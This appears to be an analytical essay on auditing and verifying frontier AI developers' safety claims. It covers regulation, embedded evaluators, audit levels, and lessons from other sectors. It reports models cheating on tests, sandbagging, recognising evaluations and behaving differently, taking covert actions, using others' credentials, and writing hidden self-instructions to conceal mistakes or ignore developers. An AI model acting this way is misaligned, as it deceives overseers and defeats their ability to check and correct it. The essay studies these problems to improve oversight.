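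It is unclear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but adds that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, as distinct from the underlying model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first letters to model developers were titled "Simple request for information". Either way, a company that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

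If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Similarly, in the FDA's remote assessments of drug factories, bad records are more likely than good ones to lead to a visit. A developer that sent complete but false answers might avoid an evaluation. However, the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the developer's answers were sufficient.

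The power to evaluate matters because the Commission previously relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not granted access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The UK AI Security Institute was then the only European authority to have tested Mythos directly.

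The Commission still needs the equipment and staff to use its new power. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In September a spokesman said the Commission could demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Searches found no published results from a Commission evaluation.

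### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company must publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. By the time it releases a new or substantially changed model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and describing how far outside evaluators took part.

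Companies can redact these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An investigator could later check whether a company had redacted a trade secret or just an embarrassing result.

From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The rule excludes auditors who own shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

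California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but don't require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses third parties when it sees fit.

The three states leave civil penalties to their attorneys general. Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A published audit that found serious failures might cost a company more through lost customers.

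Employees may be a better source of information than the documents. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

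### What an Illinois auditor would have to test

Law firms describe the Illinois audit slightly differently. Latham & Watkins says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Morrison Foerster says the audit covers the Act's requirements for frameworks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, says the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

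None of these accounts mentions a duty for the auditor to test the model. The auditor seems mainly to compare what a developer did with what the law and the developer's own framework require. Suppose a framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor could ask for the dated results for each model and catch a developer that skipped the tests. But if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, the developer could still pass the audit.

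The audit becomes much more demanding if the auditor must also judge whether controls work. To check a control meant to stop staff from copying a model, for example, an auditor could try to copy one. Reading the access policy would take an hour but show very little about whether the control works. Illinois could settle how much testing it expects by publishing guidance before 2028.

The quality of the framework also limits what the audit can find. If an auditor finds that a company has faithfully followed a weak framework, that is some evidence of the company's honesty but little evidence of its safety. The Act lists topics that a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and risks from using models inside the company, but a developer can cover a topic badly. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks, the median score was 18%.

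Annual audits also come late. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor arrives in December, the public will have used it for ten months. A report is due at release, but the developer writes it.

### California's rules for auditors

California has started to regulate the people who might carry out outside checks on AI developers. CIO Dive reports that on 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the state would qualify and designate "independent verification organizations" under SB 813.

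Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor, but both could help a buyer or insurer that wants an audit and cannot tell which auditors are competent. They also complement the Illinois law, since an auditor on California's registry would presumably be an obvious candidate for work in Illinois.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order seeking access to advanced models a month before release, where an earlier draft had sought 90 days (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

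The accord has four layers. Companies run controls on their models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The outside party assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

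On paper, this is closer to evidence of performance than a comparison with a framework, because an auditor who wants to know whether monitoring operates as intended has to see it catch something. But the accord doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so one company could hire a team to attack its systems, another could pay a consultant to read its procedures, and both could say they had kept their promise.

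Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within a company and has access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

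Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI models deceive people, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have used earlier versions internally for months. The final model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

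The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

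On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that largely matched Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

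METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If Anthropic moved a critical evaluator to the lowest tier, the public might never hear the criticism.

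Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, shows how hard it is to secure independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers who run that partnership would still have a reason to want a favorable report.

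METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

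Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The embedded team's terms look stronger, because the reported grounds for redaction do not include a general worry about helping competitors, but only a report that Anthropic badly wanted to redact would really test them.

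### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and can set its own priorities within that run.
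- Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment is the clearest example of verification because it starts from four claims that evidence could disprove. One is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would show to be false.

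OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The attestation requirement protects OpenAI against rumours, but it could also prevent Apollo from reporting the details of a problem that only employees know about.

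Critics say these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, and can speak only to certain people. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to do roughly that, but not until 2028.

Seeing colleagues fired may also lead OpenAI employees to say less to assessors, whatever the reason for the firings. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes that account.

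### A proposal for graded audits

These arrangements differ so much that readers learn very little from the phrase "independently assessed". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a common scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to private information, rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it never releases.

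The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, often about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a wider view of company-level risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
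| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access would grow with the level. It could include a model's internal workings, its training process, interviews with staff, records of safety decisions and how the company allocates its computing power. The allocation of computing power could reveal a large training run that a developer had left out of its account, much as a drug factory's ingredient purchases could reveal a batch missing from its records.

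The AAL scale would make weak audits easier to recognise. A company that now advertises an outside review would have to say it was AAL-1, and customers would know that the auditor had mostly trusted the company. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, although nobody has formally graded it. The assessments at OpenAI are harder to place on the scale because some examine a single topic in depth.

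Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, an auditor might conclude that a monitoring system covers every internal use of a model. If the company gave the model a new tool the following week, that conclusion would lapse until somebody checked again. Annual audits of the kind Illinois requires would not by themselves make findings expire in this way.

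The proposal comes from more than 40 contributors, including people at METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. Some of their organisations would gain work or influence if governments adopted it. It is also untested, since nobody has compared what auditors find at different levels of access. Researchers could do this by giving two teams different access to the same company and counting the real problems each found.

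### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest companies. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest company subject to Illinois' audit rule 1% of its annual revenue. Deciding who should pay is harder. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it model access and computing credits. It has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Donations on that scale can support a few organisations, but probably not a whole profession. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

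Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the facts most important for judging a risk may also be the ones competitors most want. Companies worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival. Thieves also target auditors' computers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises. They also suggest giving full reports to boards and sometimes regulators, and a redacted version to the public. This would help most where a regulator could act on the full report.

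There are also too few qualified auditors. A single organization, METR, is embedded at Anthropic, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and assessing a training run at OpenAI. One measure under discussion to protect secrets would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage.

The shortage of skilled auditors should be easier to fix than the one that helped halt the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessments. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a few hundred auditors might be enough. But the auditors must understand how models can cheat on tests, and AI developers also want to hire people with that skill.

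Training auditors quickly risks producing bad ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. To check an AI auditor's work, this overseer could have a second team repeat part of the audit without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

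## The conditions that made evidence reliable, and whether AI developers meet them

The cases so far differ mainly in who controlled the evidence. The last column of the table shows what was measured, either the accuracy of a claim or a change in performance.

| Who claimed what | Evidence | Who produced it | Who chose the sample | Independent source | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital trusts: care is good | About 150 indicators | Mostly the NHS | CQC | Inspectors' ratings | Risk scores did not predict ratings below Good |
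| Danish hospitals: staff follow the standards | Checks on wards | Surveyors | Surveyors | None | Surprise made no detectable difference |
| South African hospitals: they meet accreditation standards | Compliance scores | COHSASA | COHSASA | Eight indicators of quality | Compliance rose from 48% to 78%, but quality hardly changed |
| American nursing homes: few residents have serious falls | Residents' assessments | The homes | Nobody, since homes report on every resident | Hospital claims | Homes left out 43% of serious falls |
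| Drug factories: they follow manufacturing rules | Batch records and test results | The factories | FDA | Later visits, if any | Unknown |
| Gujarat's plants: pollution is within the limits | Pollution readings | Auditors | Researchers chose which readings to repeat | Engineering colleges | False passes fell sharply and pollution fell |
| Chinese cities: the air meets targets | Daily readings | City officials | City officials | Automatic monitors | Reported PM10 rose by 35% |
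| Southern Water: treated wastewater meets the limits | Samples | The company | The company | Ofwat's investigation | Ofwat found seven years of manipulation |
| Nimrod's safety team: the fire risk is tolerable | Safety case | BAE Systems and the MOD | BAE Systems and the MOD | QinetiQ, which read none of the reports | The aircraft caught fire and exploded |
| Cloud providers: security controls work | Software checks | The providers | Providers, then assessors they hire | FedRAMP's review | No figures on breaches |
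| Defence contractors: they meet the security standard | Self-assessed scores | The contractors | The contractors | None for most | No official recheck of a sample |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Survey of 16 employees | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own tests | METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate |

Where a check exposed a false claim or improved performance, some or all of these conditions held:

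- The check measured a quantity closely tied to harm, such as broken hips or particles in the air.
- Some of the evidence came from a source that the organisation did not control.
- The organisation did not choose or pay the checker.
- The organisation could not prepare the sample.
- A false report could cost somebody money or a licence.

Gujarat's new audit system came closest to meeting all five conditions, and it had the clearest effect. Exposing false reporting does not always stop it, since nursing homes still left out serious falls years after researchers first checked their reports against hospital claims.

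Several cases do not fit these conditions well. Danish hospitals did no worse when surveyors arrived unannounced, although nothing depended on the result. CQC's risk scores included death rates and waiting times but failed to predict ratings. Extra random inspections hardly reduced pollution in Gujarat. QinetiQ did not work for the Nimrod's manufacturer, but it approved the aircraft's safety case without reading it. Anthropic met almost none of the conditions, yet it told METR about a fault in one of its own experiments, which no outsider could have discovered.

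The conditions therefore make good evidence more likely but don't guarantee it. They also come from a dozen cases that somebody had a reason to study, and they often occurred together, so nobody can say which are essential.

### Claims that resemble those in other sectors

Some of AI developers' claims are about as easy to check as a cloud provider's login settings. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, and an alignment test that can block internal use. An assessor could list every saved copy and look for unencrypted ones, or compare the date of the test with the date staff first used the model.

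Incident logs resemble nursing homes' reports of falls. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In one, on 18 July, an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself while working, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this on 9 August. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries included instructions for its next instance to hide mistakes. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training Sol, and in 0.27% of those from training GPT-6 Astra.

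Astra may hide fewer mistakes than Sol, or it may be better at avoiding detection. An outsider could find out by planting known examples of hidden mistakes among the summaries and counting how many of them OpenAI's monitor flags. OpenAI warns that its published incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Claims that do not

Rare catastrophes are much harder to rule out. Suppose a developer claims that its model causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the tests are independent and none ends in disaster, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

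tests needed = 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

That comes to about 3 million tests. By comparison, METR's software suite had 228 tasks in January, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Even 228 tests without a disaster would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore has AI agents search for them by changing a task, watching how the model responds and trying again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot show how rare the failure is if it finds nothing.

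No records exist yet for claims about future capabilities, so an outsider can check only how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were.

No instrument measures a model's intentions, so researchers infer them from what the model does, the reasoning it writes and the activity inside its network. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It might do this because people told it to, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks those abilities or that it is hiding them.

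### Who controls the evidence about AI

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's records against a second source. If an AI agent attacks a company, that company has its own network logs, much as a hospital has its own bill for treating a nursing home's resident. But when a model misbehaves on the developer's own computers and affects nobody else, the developer probably holds every record of it.

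Developers also still choose most of their checkers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and decides which staff they can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would therefore have little reason to contact Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

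An earlier pilot had even tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine how it monitors its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not say what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

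False safety reports can lead to fines in the EU and some American states, though these penalties are new and largely untested. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records, a power METR lacks.

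The hardest condition to meet is a sample that nobody can prepare for. Even if an auditor arrives at a developer's office without notice, the model may still detect that it is being tested. Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to judge a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car drove a set pattern on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, explains that Volkswagen wrote software, known as a "defeat device", that kept the emission controls working during official tests and switched them off in ordinary driving. The laboratory's readings could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the car's emissions on the road. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors reported false numbers.

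In November 2012 the ICCT asked for the tests that would expose Volkswagen's fraud. It hoped that testing diesel cars sold in the United States would show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. His team at West Virginia University was not looking for fraud. It received about $69,000 for the work, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report.

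Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. They drove the cars on set routes in California, and took one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at a laboratory of California's air regulator, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. For those two cars, the researchers could compare laboratory results with road results.

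On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and another 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The WVU team took three months to measure the excess and submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but the cause was not established until its engineers admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, more than a year after the report.

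Europe was already preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements of European diesels, and all but one of the organisations that supplied the data belonged to the European Commission's working group on such tests. After the scandal, the UK government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme* said that approval would in future include a real-driving test and a more representative laboratory test. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* later found suspicious emissions well beyond one company, across diesels that regulators had approved before the road tests began.

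The AI equivalent of testing a car's emissions on the road would be to measure a model in ordinary use. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust on any journey, but a model's worst failures may not appear in months of use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately and could eventually explain it. A model can learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no engineer who can explain the behaviour and no line of code that causes it.

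### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the measure of ranking accuracy that Griffiths and colleagues used for CQC, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real session, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

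The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores show whether models can recognise tests, not how often they think about being tested when nobody asks. The results also depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found signs of this ability. In all six models it studied, researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether it was reading a test prompt or a real one. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

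### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem when they tried to train models not to deceive people. They looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After training, the share of tests with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models might have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

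After training, the models mentioned more often that they were being tested. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. For o3, this increase could explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, even if every additional run that mentioned testing would otherwise have involved a covert action. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and the study's counts would miss that.

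Anthropic tried to measure how much recognising a test affected a model's behaviour. When its researchers suppressed the features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise artificial scenarios, misbehaviour increased in some tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained some, but not all, of its good results. Anthropic suspected that the model was not trying to fool anyone, and that recognising a test reminded it of its principles. In either case, the test results are unreliable evidence for a regulator, because the model may behave differently when it does not recognise a test.

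A newer result is more striking but more tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put two Anthropic models in a test with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and tried the line in only one environment.

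Not every study finds a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026)). In 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real sessions, the models wrote that they were being tested.

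The purpose the models inferred for the test seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% when they inferred that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. OpenAI's researchers caution that they matched tests to real sessions only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

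A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is a fixed amount worse than test results. It may be better or worse, and the difference may change with each model. The correction is also becoming more important. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

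### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

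| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

How cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model tries ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would therefore be below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two.

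METR, an independent evaluator, did not consider any of its three estimates robust. To conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research, it therefore had to rely partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores provided by Sol's developer, OpenAI. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

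METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problem. It would worry more if later models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A regulator could easily miss this and reward a developer for a fall in detected cheating. As with medication errors in Dutch care homes, the count is of little use unless somebody also measures how many cases go undetected.

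### The argument for using these methods on AI developers

The argument that regulators should demand performance evidence from AI developers has five premises:

1. Performance evidence can expose false claims that documents would not.
2. AI developers make claims that such evidence could disprove.
3. Outsiders can obtain the evidence without letting the developer select it.
4. A model's behaviour during a check is a good guide to its behaviour in use.
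5. Somebody will act on a bad result.

The hospital studies that critics of performance evidence can cite mostly tested whether inspections and accreditation improve care, and they found little measurable effect. Studies that compared claims with independent records, as with nursing-home falls and pollution in Gujarat, found false claims that had been hidden in the paperwork. A regulator deciding whether to believe a developer mainly needs the second kind of result, but a regulator that wants developers to become safer will need more than that.

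A stronger objection is that regulators would check what is easy to check. A developer could pass every test of encryption and record-keeping while nobody knew whether its model might cause a catastrophe, and passing could give false comfort. Regulators can break the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe into smaller claims that evidence could disprove, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI. This helps, but evidence for each part of an argument does not establish the whole, just as tests of the Nimrod's separate parts would probably not have revealed the danger.

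Developers object to giving outsiders unrestricted access because a leak could help competitors or attackers. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA can still demand their batch records. A regulator can keep evidence confidential and publish only its conclusions, though the public then has to trust the regulator. METR's access at Anthropic suggests the practical problems are manageable. But that access is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would be less likely to grant it.

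Evaluation awareness is the best reason to doubt that test results carry over to real use. OpenAI's comparison partly eases this doubt, because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real sessions. A test can therefore rank models correctly even when it gets their failure rates wrong. Developers can also replay real conversations with a new model, but OpenAI says that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can still let the model tell that it is being tested. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but it can only start once the model is in use, and monitors can miss misbehaviour. A regulator could combine these sources to assess common failures with some confidence. For rare and deliberate failures, the premise that test results carry over to real use is the weakest part of the argument.

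Good evidence is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened with the failing nursing home in Portlaoise. AI evaluators have even less power than HIQA. METR, for example, cannot stop a release. The European Commission, at least, can fine developers and restrict their models. Developers also sometimes act without being forced, as OpenAI did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on its own tests. A regulator could not count on that when a delay would make the company lose its lead.

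### Why documents still matter

Performance evidence has to be judged against a standard, and the standard is usually a document. A reading of Volkswagen's exhaust was alarming because the law set a limit. METR could say that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement because OpenAI had defined that threshold in its safety framework. Researchers could show that OpenAI's embedded assessments fell short because they could compare them with Altman's public promise of "employee-like access".

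AI developers write most of these standards themselves, so a company can choose vague words or drop a threshold that its model has exceeded, as xAI did. A law can set some standards directly. It can also require companies to publish and justify every change, as Illinois does, so that an inspector can judge a company's conduct by the standards it had published at the time.

The wording of a claim also determines whether evidence can count against the company. If OpenAI had claimed that it could stop a model's output "promptly", instead of within 35 seconds, it could defend almost any time an inspector measured.
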